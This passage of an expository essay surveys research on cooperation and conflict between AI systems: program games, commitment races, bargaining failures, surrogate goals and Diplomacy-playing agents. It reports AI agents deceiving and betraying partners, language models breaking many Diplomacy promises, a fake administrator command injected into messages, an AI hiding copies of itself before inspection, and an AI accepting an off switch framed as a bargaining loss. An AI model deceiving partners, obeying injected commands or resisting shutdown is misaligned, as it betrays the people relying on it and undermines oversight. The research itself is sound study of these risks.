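*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability on 239 programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and still 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes on programs that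 used randomness.

That may be accurate enough for a deal. Suppose A is committed to cooperating whenever it judges B's program cooperative, and misjudges cooperators and betrayers equally often. With 88 per cent accuracy, B expects 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 from cooperating and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 from betraying. B does better by cooperating as long as A is right more than five times in seven. But nobody wrote the test programs to mislead a reader, and B would have good reason to write one that does. The test also used an opponent that always cooperates, whereas A needs to know how B's program will respond to A's own.

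Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent then saw the other's code and the results and wrote a new program, for ten generations in all, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

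Agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. The researchers then modelled a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population was stable if all its agents cooperated, and also if all of them deceived. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, agents told only to maximise their score took over the population.

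The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first generation. They soon relied much more on past play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple reciprocal strategies. This limits what the experiment shows about reading code, because repeated play can support cooperation by itself.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary English. In each encounter, one player read the other's strategy, then either shared a sum equally or kept all of it. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, decided what each of nine strategies would do when paired with each of the nine, including a copy of itself, which gave 81 decisions. Two newer models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them. The strategy "share if and only if the other would share with me" scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping the whole sum came last with 40.4.

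When the top strategy met itself, its text allowed both sharing and taking, and Claude, as the judge, chose sharing. Another judge might have chosen taking, whereas FairBot's cooperation follows from a theorem. The set-up also guaranteed that each player followed the strategy it displayed, which real AIs would have to establish for themselves.

### How much each side must see

Real AIs would probably know only part of how their partners work. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight small fixed programs, not language models. Each program receives a signal about which program it is facing, and a transparency score from 0 to 1 measures what fraction of the uncertainty the signal removes. A program cooperates only if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. The researchers varied both the transparency and the confidence required, and simulated populations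 in which successful programs spread.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signals were about behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual betrayal. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold fell to 0.14 when programs required only 50 per cent confidence, and rose to full transparency when they required certainty. These sharp thresholds depend on the answer to the open question about proofs of failed searches. Under the other assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but without a single cutoff.

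The kind of information the signal reveals matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues proved that transparency achieves nothing if each side can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other but acts differently. If neither program randomises, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual betrayal. In their testing example, A has seen B's program only on certain test cases, so B can switch to one that behaves well on those and betrays A everywhere else. Tests deter betrayal only if B's program can't distinguish them from real dealings.

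### Neural networks instead of short programs

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot result as a proof of concept and notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way people cannot. Asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet". They considered the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their model.

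A modern AI's behavior depends mainly on billions of learned numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how advanced AIs might make credible commitments, and argues that large learned systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. AIs might even be worse than people at establishing trust, because they did not evolve to live together as people did.

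AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read. Leskelä suggests that early advanced AIs might make poor partners despite their abilities, and that their successors might become transparent because transparency lets them make more deals. But a readable design may be less capable or take longer to build. Dividing an AI into parts that others can check one by one might not help, since a part that looks harmless alone can still serve a harmful plan.

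Reading an AI's code also doesn't reveal what the AI did beforehand. It could hide a copy of itself with different goals, or start an attack, and then show its partner its code. Even if nothing in the code were deceptive, the partner would still have to search the world for such threats. This is harder when the other AI is more capable, because it may know hiding places that its partner would never think to check.

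The partner must also check that the code it inspected is the code that is running. An AI's owner can publish a hash of its weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if any of the weights did. Anyone who later receives the weights can check that they match the hash, but the hash doesn't show that a given machine is using them. Some chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, though the partner must then trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from weights matching the hash, without revealing the weights. For large models, producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

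None of these methods shows what the network will do in an untested situation or stops its owner from running a second AI alongside it. A smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger, goes further by holding deposits from both sides and paying them out under agreed conditions. It can enforce terms automatically, as the game software does in some experiments with trained agents, but only for assets it controls and events it can verify.

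### An arbitrator or a network of trust

If two AIs can't read each other, they could jointly build a much more powerful system to check whether each intends to keep its promises. Leskelä calls this an arbitrator. It wouldn't need the power to punish anyone, so AIs that disagree about what the laws should be might accept it. If several equally capable AIs built it together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it.

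The arbitrator would have to remain much more capable than the AIs it judges, so it would need more computing power whenever they improved. The deals it makes possible must be worth more than that computing power. Leskelä notes that the expense might be temporary, if the most important agreements come early and then hold. But a system far more capable than all others is close to a singleton, and the parties would have to trust it to continue acting only as a judge.

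Even a vastly more capable arbitrator might fail to read a complex mind. Leskelä points out that researchers still mostly can't explain the behavior of a roundworm with 302 neurons. The comparison may be too pessimistic for AIs. Biologists have mapped the worm's connections but know much less about how strong each one is, whereas an inspector could have all of an AI's weights and run copies of it in any situation. If direct reading fails, the arbitrator would have to judge an AI by its origins, past conduct and small inconsistencies in its behavior.

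It takes less effort to build on trust that already exists. In Leskelä's example, A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C can then make agreements through B. In a game-theory model that Leskelä cites, such go-betweens get a larger share of the gains, which would be a reason to take on the role.

Such a network depends on links that exist partly by chance, and longer chains of links are less reliable. If three links each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chain works only about 73 per cent of the time. A go-between could also vouch falsely for a partner if it gained enough from the betrayal.

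### Machines, delegates and reputation

A simple device can sometimes make a commitment credible because anyone can see how it works. The Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch a nuclear strike in response to sensor readings, with little human involvement. Leskelä warns that such devices are only as reliable as their triggers, and unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to nuclear near-launches. They are also too crude for most trade agreements, and a clever AI may have arranged the surroundings so that the device never triggers.

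An AI could instead appoint a delegate with different goals, just as a company might pay its manager to keep the firm in the market whatever happens to profits, so that rivals expect it to resist pressure. But the partner then has to verify the delegate's goals, which may be no easier than verifying the original AI's. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one negotiation while the other side watches. Carrying out the agreement afterwards may still require a more general AI whose goals are as hard to check as the original AI's.

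Reputation works without either AI inspecting the other's code, but it restrains an AI only while there are future deals to lose. Leskelä adds that an AI planning for the long term would behave honestly while the stakes are low, whatever it intended to do later, so its record proves little. AIs could reduce this danger by splitting a large exchange into many small steps, so that neither side gains much from a single betrayal. Some decisions can't be split this way, such as whether to launch a first strike.

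An AI might also keep its promises because it values honesty for its own sake, or because it follows a decision theory that recommends keeping them. Others would still need evidence of this, perhaps from how its developers trained it.

Leskelä concludes that these methods generally favour cooperation over threats. Most of them require the other side to take part in a demanding check, and the target of a threat has little reason to help make it more credible. The main exception is the simple automatic device, which can make a threat credible without the target's help.

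## Two AI powers that fight although both lose by it

If both sides would lose something in a war, there is a settlement that both prefer to fighting. States have still fought many wars that left both sides worse off. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, asked when AGIs would do the same. They built on Fearon's explanations for such wars: each side may hide its strength, neither may be able to commit to the terms, or the prize may be impossible to divide. They also considered miscoordination, in which several deals would work but the two sides hold out for different ones.

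### Hidden strength

Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. B may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of victory from 0.3 to 0.7. A thinks B is equally likely to have the weapon or not, and can make one final offer.

War is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. If A offers 60, B accepts in either case and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 20. If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 50 to A on average, so A makes it, and war follows half the time. A would make the low offer as long as it put the chance of a strong B below two thirds.

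B can't prevent the war by announcing that it has the weapon, because a weak B would make the same announcement to get the better offer. It could show A the weapon, but A might then find a way to counter it.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem to be unusually severe between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not translate into odds of victory, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently and reach different odds. If each put its own chance of victory at 0.65 in a dispute like the one above, each would want at least 55 of the 100, and no division could satisfy both.

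States face a similar difficulty when they judge one another's AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can reveal an adversary's weapons and the approximate capacity of its data centres, but not which algorithms run inside them. Spies in the leading project would reduce this uncertainty, but it will grow if developers keep their best models for internal use.

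### A shift of power

Two sides can also fight when neither hides anything. Suppose A and B must divide a prize of 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. Each side loses 10 in a war, and the winner of a war today takes both prizes. B has a 0.8 chance of winning today, but A is growing stronger, so B's chance tomorrow will be only 0.2.

| | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 | 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 |
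| Peace without promises, at best for B | 100 + 30 = 130 | 0 + 70 = 70 |
| Peace without promises, at worst for B if it gets all of today's prize | 100 + 10 = 110 | 0 + 90 = 90 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 55 tomorrow | 100 + 55 = 155 | 0 + 45 = 45 |

Tomorrow A could get 70 by fighting, so it will leave B no more than 30. If A bargains as hard as it can, it will leave B only 10, which is all B could then expect from a war. Even if A gives up all of today's prize, peace is worth at most 130 to B, so B attacks because it expects more from a war today.

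Any binding promise that gives B between 50 and 70 tomorrow would leave both better off than this war. But tomorrow A will gain by breaking any promise to give B more than 30. B knows this today, so a non-binding promise doesn't stop the attack, even if A is sincere.

A smaller shift of power would be less dangerous. If B's chance of victory fell only to 0.7, even the worst settlement tomorrow would bring it 60, and peace would be worth 160. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational parties may still be able to prevent war by bargaining when power shifts continuously. Sudden jumps are therefore the greater worry, and Goldstein sees several possible sources in AI. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as developers trained larger models, and AIs that help improve AI could greatly speed up progress.

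A settlement can shift power between the two sides. Goldstein's examples are an AI accepting an off switch, which weakens it in every later negotiation, and people letting an AI improve itself, which weakens them against it from then on. A compromise only makes the shift smaller. He compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. Two AI powers might find it just as hard to divide a chip factory that both need in order to grow.

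### Prizes that cannot be split

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs each needed 60 per cent of the universe, so no division could satisfy both. A lottery could replace their war, but only if the loser accepts the result, and in Dai's example of the ten-sided die the stronger country did not. An indivisible prize therefore leads to war mainly when the parties can't commit to the outcome of a draw or to a side-payment, so two AIs that could solve the commitment problem would also solve most of the problem of indivisibility.

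### Incompatible demands

Two AIs that hide nothing and always keep their word can still fight if they have committed themselves to different deals. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants that must agree on a time for their users to meet:

| | Second AI picks slot 1 | Second AI picks slot 2 | Second AI picks slot 3 |
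|---|---|---|---|
| First AI picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First AI picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First AI picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number is the first user's payoff. If each user expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, each submits a program that accepts only that user's favourite slot, so the users never meet and both get nothing.

With higher stakes, the same reasoning can lead to a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the problem in 2019. Suppose two equal powers could split 100 evenly, and war is worth 30 to each. If A irrevocably commits to demanding 65, B does better to accept 35 than to fight. Committing is better for A than an even split if A thinks the chance that B will yield is above four sevenths. B can reason the same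 way. If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands total 130, and they go to war.

Whoever commits first has the advantage, so each side has reason to commit before thinking it through. An AI could bind itself early in its development, when it understands little about its rivals, and its far more capable successors would inherit the commitment.

Reading each other's source code does not remove the problem. DiGiovanni wrote in an online discussion that the agents in a commitment race lack common knowledge before they choose their programs. FairBot can verify that another FairBot will cooperate, but somebody had to choose both programs first. DiGiovanni added that when the two sides' positions differ, several outcomes can look like the obvious fair one.

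Two AIs can clash without either being greedy. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Center on Long-Term Risk) describes AIs that refuse any offer they consider unfair, so that others can't exploit them. If one thinks a fair deal maximizes the total benefit and the other thinks it splits the benefit equally, each may reject the other's best offer. They may also start with different assumptions, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff. In a neural network, such assumptions could depend on the random numbers used to start training.

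The article compares this to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. If upbringing can change people's sense of an acceptable offer this much, separate training could do the same to AIs. There is weaker evidence on what happens when members of different cultures play each other. Most studies found less cooperation, but distrust of strangers could also explain that.

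### Limits on a war that has begun

Miscoordination can also turn a small war into a large one. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back as well.

People have found such limits using focal points, which are options that stand out to both sides without any discussion. Shorelines, national borders and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons have served as focal points. Goldstein argues that many of these would be missing from a war between humans and AIs. The AIs might have no civilians or territory, and the computers they run on might be inside human cities. People could not then protect their cities by threatening to retaliate in kind.

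He suggests giving AIs a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" in advance that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. Two AI powers might need such arrangements less, because each would have data centres, factories and power supplies to lose.

When the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* appeared online, one reader objected that it imagined a united human side and a united AI side. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. The model applies better to two AIs that can seriously hurt each other than to people and an AI vastly stronger than them. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting people and would have little reason to bargain, a case Goldstein compares to people stepping on anthills.

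### What AIs could do that states cannot

Clifton and colleagues see reasons to think advanced AIs could avoid many of these wars. Each AI could give the other a copy of itself to inspect, which no head of state can do. The two could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. In the example of shifting power, A could hand its assets today to a successor that will give B its 55 tomorrow, so A would have no opportunity to break the promise.

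Inspection can harm the side being inspected if it reveals a weakness that the other side can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton have therefore studied conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other is bound to use it in an agreed way. In the example of the secret weapon, copies of A and B could run on a sealed computer. B's copy would show the weapon to A's copy, and the computer would output only B's true chance of victory. If A had bound itself beforehand to offer 65 to a strong B, B would get 65 instead of the 60 it could expect from war, and A would get 35 instead of 20. A weak B could no longer pretend to be strong, and A would not learn how to counter the weapon.

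Such a scheme needs a machine that both sides trust and a reliable way for each side to commit itself. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why even very capable AIs might not solve the problem in time:

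- In the early stages of a race, an AI that stops to redesign itself so that others can read it may fall behind. It might prefer to stay opaque and keep up.
- The ability to start a destructive war could arrive before the ability to inspect a rival or build a trustworthy successor. For a while, AIs would then be little better than human governments at making peace.
- Some facts may take too much computation to verify. If the only way to learn how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight were to simulate it in many possible wars, no rival might be able to afford the check.

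Racing pressure and the lack of tools for making peace would matter most in the early years, when power is also likely to shift fastest. An AI that expected to be overtaken within months would have a motive to attack and little time to arrange a deal.

Speed makes this worse. Hammond and colleagues warn that as governments and companies delegate more decisions to AI agents, conflicts could escalate faster than people can intervene. Goldstein expects AIs to force the humans they face to decide quickly, and notes that faster decisions produce more errors. Delegation might still help if the agents were better than people at finding a settlement, but if fast agents made incompatible demands, people would have no time to correct them.

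### Stronger commitments and worse threats

An AI that can bind itself to a peace treaty may also be able to bind itself to a threat. Suppose A demands 30 from B and threatens to do 60 of damage if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would lose A 10, so B can ignore it if A can't commit. If A can prove that it will carry out the threat, B does better to hand over the 30. Miller and colleagues list threats and blackmail, as well as promises, among an AI's possible reasons for modifying its own utility function.

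B can defend itself by committing never to give in. If A learns of this in time, it has no reason to make the threat. But if both commit before either knows what the other has done, A carries out the threat. B then loses 60 and A loses 10. Two AIs that were unable to commit would have avoided this loss.

Leskelä argues that the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it, which is somewhat reassuring. The argument is weaker if AIs routinely let others inspect them to make ordinary deals, because a partner who checks an AI's promises may also find its threats. An AI might refuse to inspect its partners, but it would then lose those deals.

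### Keeping the threat and removing the damage

Researchers have proposed a more modest remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, which doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. Both sides change how they act in a way that never leaves either worse off than it would have been without the change, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. For example, they could replace a war with a lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

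DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such improvements with programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default plan, which can be as aggressive as its owner likes. Each program reads the other and works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same better outcome, they carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the scheduling game, the two stubborn programs could both specify slot 3 as their fallback, and each user would get 1 instead of nothing.

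An owner might refuse to use such a program for fear of losing bargaining power, since a rival can more safely make harsh demands if a clash between demands no longer does harm. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every player will still choose some program that renegotiates if two conditions hold. The player must be certain that the other program won't treat it worse merely for being willing to renegotiate, and must prefer renegotiation when the expected payoff is the same. Under similar assumptions, players who act on their own beliefs are guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they could get in any Pareto optimal outcome.

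This is a floor, and it can be low. In the scheduling game it is 1 for each user, while agreeing on slot 1 or slot 2 would give them a total of 4. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that in some cases the players get no more than the floor, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. Their proofs assume that each program can read the other exactly and recognise it as a renegotiating program. Players can reach the floor without first agreeing on a particular improvement, but to get more they have to name the same one, and they could disagree about which to name.

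### Burning money instead of harming people

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement that protects the target of a threat. Suppose Bob has an AI agent, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, and carrying out the threat still costs her $100, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out.

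In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both the same way. A model that knows the second threat is harmless may be less willing to give in to it, which makes the instruction harder to follow.

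The researchers tried an explanatory prompt, further training, and a three-step procedure, which they ran with and without extra training for the second step. In the procedure, the model first decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If so, the model rewrites that threat as the ordinary threat it replaces. The model then answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, so it has no reason to treat the threat as harmless.

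Further training and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt. The procedure had the fewest side effects, since a message without a surrogate threat goes to the original model. The prompt and the training sometimes caused strong unwanted changes in other situations. An agent could, for example, start trying to prevent the loss of money when nobody has made a threat. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, so they are weak evidence of how precisely current models would follow such a goal.

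The approach also requires Alice to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burned money, or she will keep to the old threat. Even then, if the agent cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to the old threat, but that could backfire if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal and made the old threat anyway. A surrogate goal also doesn't protect Bob from extortion, since he may still have to leave the market.

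According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the main attraction of a surrogate goal is that it doesn't harm the other side, unlike a commitment never to yield. Bob also doesn't need to judge who has the stronger bargaining position. In principle, an AI power could adopt a surrogate goal before a crisis even if its rival did nothing but notice.

### AIs that want to fight

So far in this section, both sides have regarded war as a loss. Clifton and colleagues also consider AIs with conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite or a desire for revenge. Training could produce these by accident. An AI that learns in contests where only the winner earns a reward may come to value a rival's losses, and one that learns from human examples may pick up human vindictiveness.

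Even mild spite makes peace harder. With a prize of 100, a 0.6 chance of victory for A and costs of 10 each, the bargaining range for A's share ran from 50 to 70. If each side values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain of its own, the range shrinks to between about 57 and 63. If each values the two equally, the only possible settlement gives A exactly 60, and both sides are indifferent between that and war. If each values the other's loss more than its own gain, no settlement is acceptable to both.

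Better tools for inspection and commitment don't help spiteful AIs avoid conflict, and could make them more dangerous if they used the tools to make threats. Developers would have to prevent spiteful preferences from forming, or find and remove them during training. This might be easier than solving every bargaining problem in advance, because a developer can look for spite in its own AI without a rival's cooperation.

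### Loyal AIs and separate developers

An AI without spite that does exactly what its developers want could still fail to make peace. The Center on Long-Term Risk article argues this using the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to it. Making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed peace, since intelligence alone is not enough for two sides to agree on one of several reasonable deals.

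According to the article, very capable AIs might work out the correct rule for dividing gains, but training is not certain to produce AIs that reason this way. Any rule favours one side, so the AIs would have to bargain over which rule to use. They could also be bound by commitments from earlier in their development.

The article therefore argues that human developers are better placed to act. They know less than their future AIs will about which arrangement would favour whom, so they have less reason to hold out for a particular one. The early agreements between powers that Forethought describes rely on the same kind of uncertainty. Developers could train their AIs to handle disputes in compatible ways, or build a single system together. A joint system would remove the bargaining between AIs, but it would be harder to govern. Compatible training is probably cheaper, and once the developers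 agree on a standard, neither gains by departing from it.

Developers may still fail to agree on a standard, because each standard will suit some of them better than others. If one developer is clearly ahead, the rest can adapt to its choice. In a close race, each may commit to its own standard before it knows what the others have chosen. The article suggests holding tournaments in which AIs from different laboratories negotiate before release, so that their developers can discover a clash while it is still easy to fix.

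Goldstein suggests that a wide range of AI designs might protect people, because AIs that think in very different ways would find it harder to act together against humans. But those differences would also make it harder for the AIs to settle their disputes, and people could be caught in the resulting wars.

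## Trained agents in games of alliance

The arguments about mergers, readable code and war mostly start from what a rational agent would choose. Researchers have also put learning agents into games where an alliance helps its members, to see whether they form one. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries moves, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that raised it, so it could learn to form alliances without being told what an ally is.

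### Three players and fifteen chips

One of the simplest such games comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gave three players five chips each, with a different colour for each player. On each turn, a player either gives a chip of their own colour to another player or discards it. The game ends after 15 turns, when nobody has any chips of their own colour left. The player holding the most chips gets a payoff of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

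If all three players throw away all their chips, they tie and each gets a payoff of 1/3. If two players swap a chip, they finish with one chip and a payoff of 1/2 each, while the third gets nothing, so any two players would do better as allies. But the swap takes two turns, and if A gives B a chip, B can then throw away all of its own chips, win alone and get a payoff of 1. Nobody has a reason to give a chip on the last turn, so nobody can expect one in return on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

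The learning agents reached the same outcome without reasoning this way. They gave away some chips early in training, when their moves were still close to random, but soon stopped. Every game then ended in a three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one player with a simple program that copied whatever the first player did. The first player now learned to give, and the two shared the win. A learner could discover the benefit of giving when its partner was certain to reciprocate, but three learners did not develop reciprocity among themselves.

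Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games with two moves each and a fixed total payoff. In 54 per cent of them, one player could create a dilemma of this kind for the other two by sticking to a fixed strategy. In one such game, each player gets a third of the payoff if all three make the same move. Otherwise, the player whose move differs gets nothing and the other two get half each. If the third player never changes its move, the other two can beat it by both picking the other move. But a player who tries this alone gets nothing. The learners ended up copying the third player, which always earns at least a third.

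### What binding offers changed

Hughes and colleagues then let the agents in the gifting game make contracts. At each step, a player could name a partner, the move it wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two players' offers matched, the game software blocked every other move, so neither could break the deal. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently shared the win and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated during training as each tried to avoid being left out.

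In a second version, an agent could break its contract. It had six steps to keep its promise and lost 1 point if it failed, which is the most a player can win in the whole game. Agents in this version tend to learn to sign nothing, because an untrained agent moves almost at random and is penalized for breaking the contracts it signs. So the researchers forced the agents to offer a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, and only later signed contracts to exchange them. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their contracts.

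Because the total payoff was fixed, contracts only moved payoff from the excluded player to the two allies. People who could not join contracts between AIs could end up in the excluded player's position.

### Punishing betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of the supply centres on a map of Europe. A player's armies and fleets often need support from another player's units to advance. The players negotiate before each round of moves, but their promises are not binding, and they all reveal their orders at once.

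Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with DeepMind agents that had learned a version of the game without communication, first by imitating human players and then by reinforcement learning. They gave these agents two ways to make deals. One let two agents agree not to attack each other in the next turn, and the other let them agree on exactly what each of their units would do. To compare joint plans, an agent simulated the next turn, multiplied the two sides' gains over having no deal, and looked for a plan with a high product. A plan that gains 3 for each side (a score of 9) therefore ranks above one that gains 5 for one side and 1 for the other (a score of 5).

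At first the deals were binding. Agents that could make peace pacts won up to 56 per cent more often than the same agents when they could not negotiate, and agents that could agree on joint plans won up to about two and a half times as often.

The researchers then added agents that could break their word. One type ignored its agreements when choosing a move. A cleverer type chose its best move assuming its partner would keep the deal, and it won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

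Two kinds of punishment reduced this advantage. Some agents stopped negotiating with a player after its first betrayal. Others, called sanctioning agents, responded to a betrayal by spending the rest of the game trying to maximise their own chance of winning minus the traitor's. From then on they valued the traitor's loss as much as their own gain, as a spiteful AI would even without a betrayal. When most players were sanctioning agents, the clever traitors won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

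Kramár and colleagues also tuned a more patient traitor to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from betrayal was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was small enough. It honoured 99.8 per cent of its peace pacts and 99.7 per cent of its joint plans. With peace pacts, its first betrayal came on average at turn 82, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53 per cent of the games in which it betrayed somebody, but over all games it won only 1.7 per cent more often than a sanctioning agent.

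Punishment thus made nearly all the agreements in these games reliable. The same figures support Leskelä's warning that an AI's record of keeping promises proves little if it has not yet had a good opportunity to break one, because this agent would have seemed a perfect ally to anyone who saw only the first 80 turns.

Human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game itself rewards this strategy, so people and machines both arrive at it. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because the agent didn't invent the strategy. The researchers chose the two quantities it tracked, and tuning set only the two thresholds.

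The designers also built in the sanctioning agents' habit of punishing traitors, rather than having the agents learn it. Punishing a traitor lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, so an agent free to change its behavior might leave the job to others or start breaking agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was nearly, but not fully, stable. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents, a reputation system, or something like a court could help.

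### Diplomacy in ordinary language

The DeepMind agents exchanged formal proposals, while Cicero, which Meta introduced the same year, negotiated with people in ordinary English. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system that inferred the other players' intentions from the conversation (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

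Cicero's promises were not binding, and its league score does not measure how many it kept. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero won most of its games even though people were still better at persuasion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on professional players' experience of Cicero, describes it as an agent that learned to exploit the negotiation phase. Its wins are therefore stronger evidence that it planned well than that it was a good ally.

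Later researchers tested general-purpose language models on Diplomacy without special training for the game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest of these models and built to reason at length, scored much worse when players could negotiate. The models mostly proposed deals that benefited both sides, but they did not change their approach when a partner betrayed them or a new alliance formed.

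*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for o3, a later OpenAI model. Without negotiation, o3 clearly outscored the Chinese model Kimi K2, but its lead nearly vanished when negotiation was allowed. The paper suggests that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. That would make o3 a better ally, unlike the explanation *SPIN-Bench* gives for o1, which is that the volume of messages overwhelmed it.

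Duffy and colleagues also counted broken promises for four models, over eight games each. A second language model picked out the promises the tested model made as France, and another instance checked them against the orders France then gave. The share of broken promises ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. The models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack, but only 10 to 30 per cent of those to stay out of another player's way.

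The researchers read this pattern as a sign that the models understand which promises would put them at a disadvantage if kept. Incompetence could also explain much of it. A model can keep a promise to stay away by doing nothing, but to keep a promise to join an attack it must write a correct order, and in the main tests the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders. A failure to act counted as a broken promise. The checking was also imprecise, since the judges agreed with one another on 84 per cent of a sample of 50 messages.

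The experiment had no fixed penalty for betrayal, though other players could become hostile, and they could also be tricked out of their hostility. In a separate test, a player whom all the others regarded as an enemy tried to win them over, and lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command inserted into a message shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best ordinary method, but an alliance that one side gets by overriding the other's instructions is not a deal in any useful sense. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral Small, so stronger models might resist these tactics.

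### Promises without a penalty

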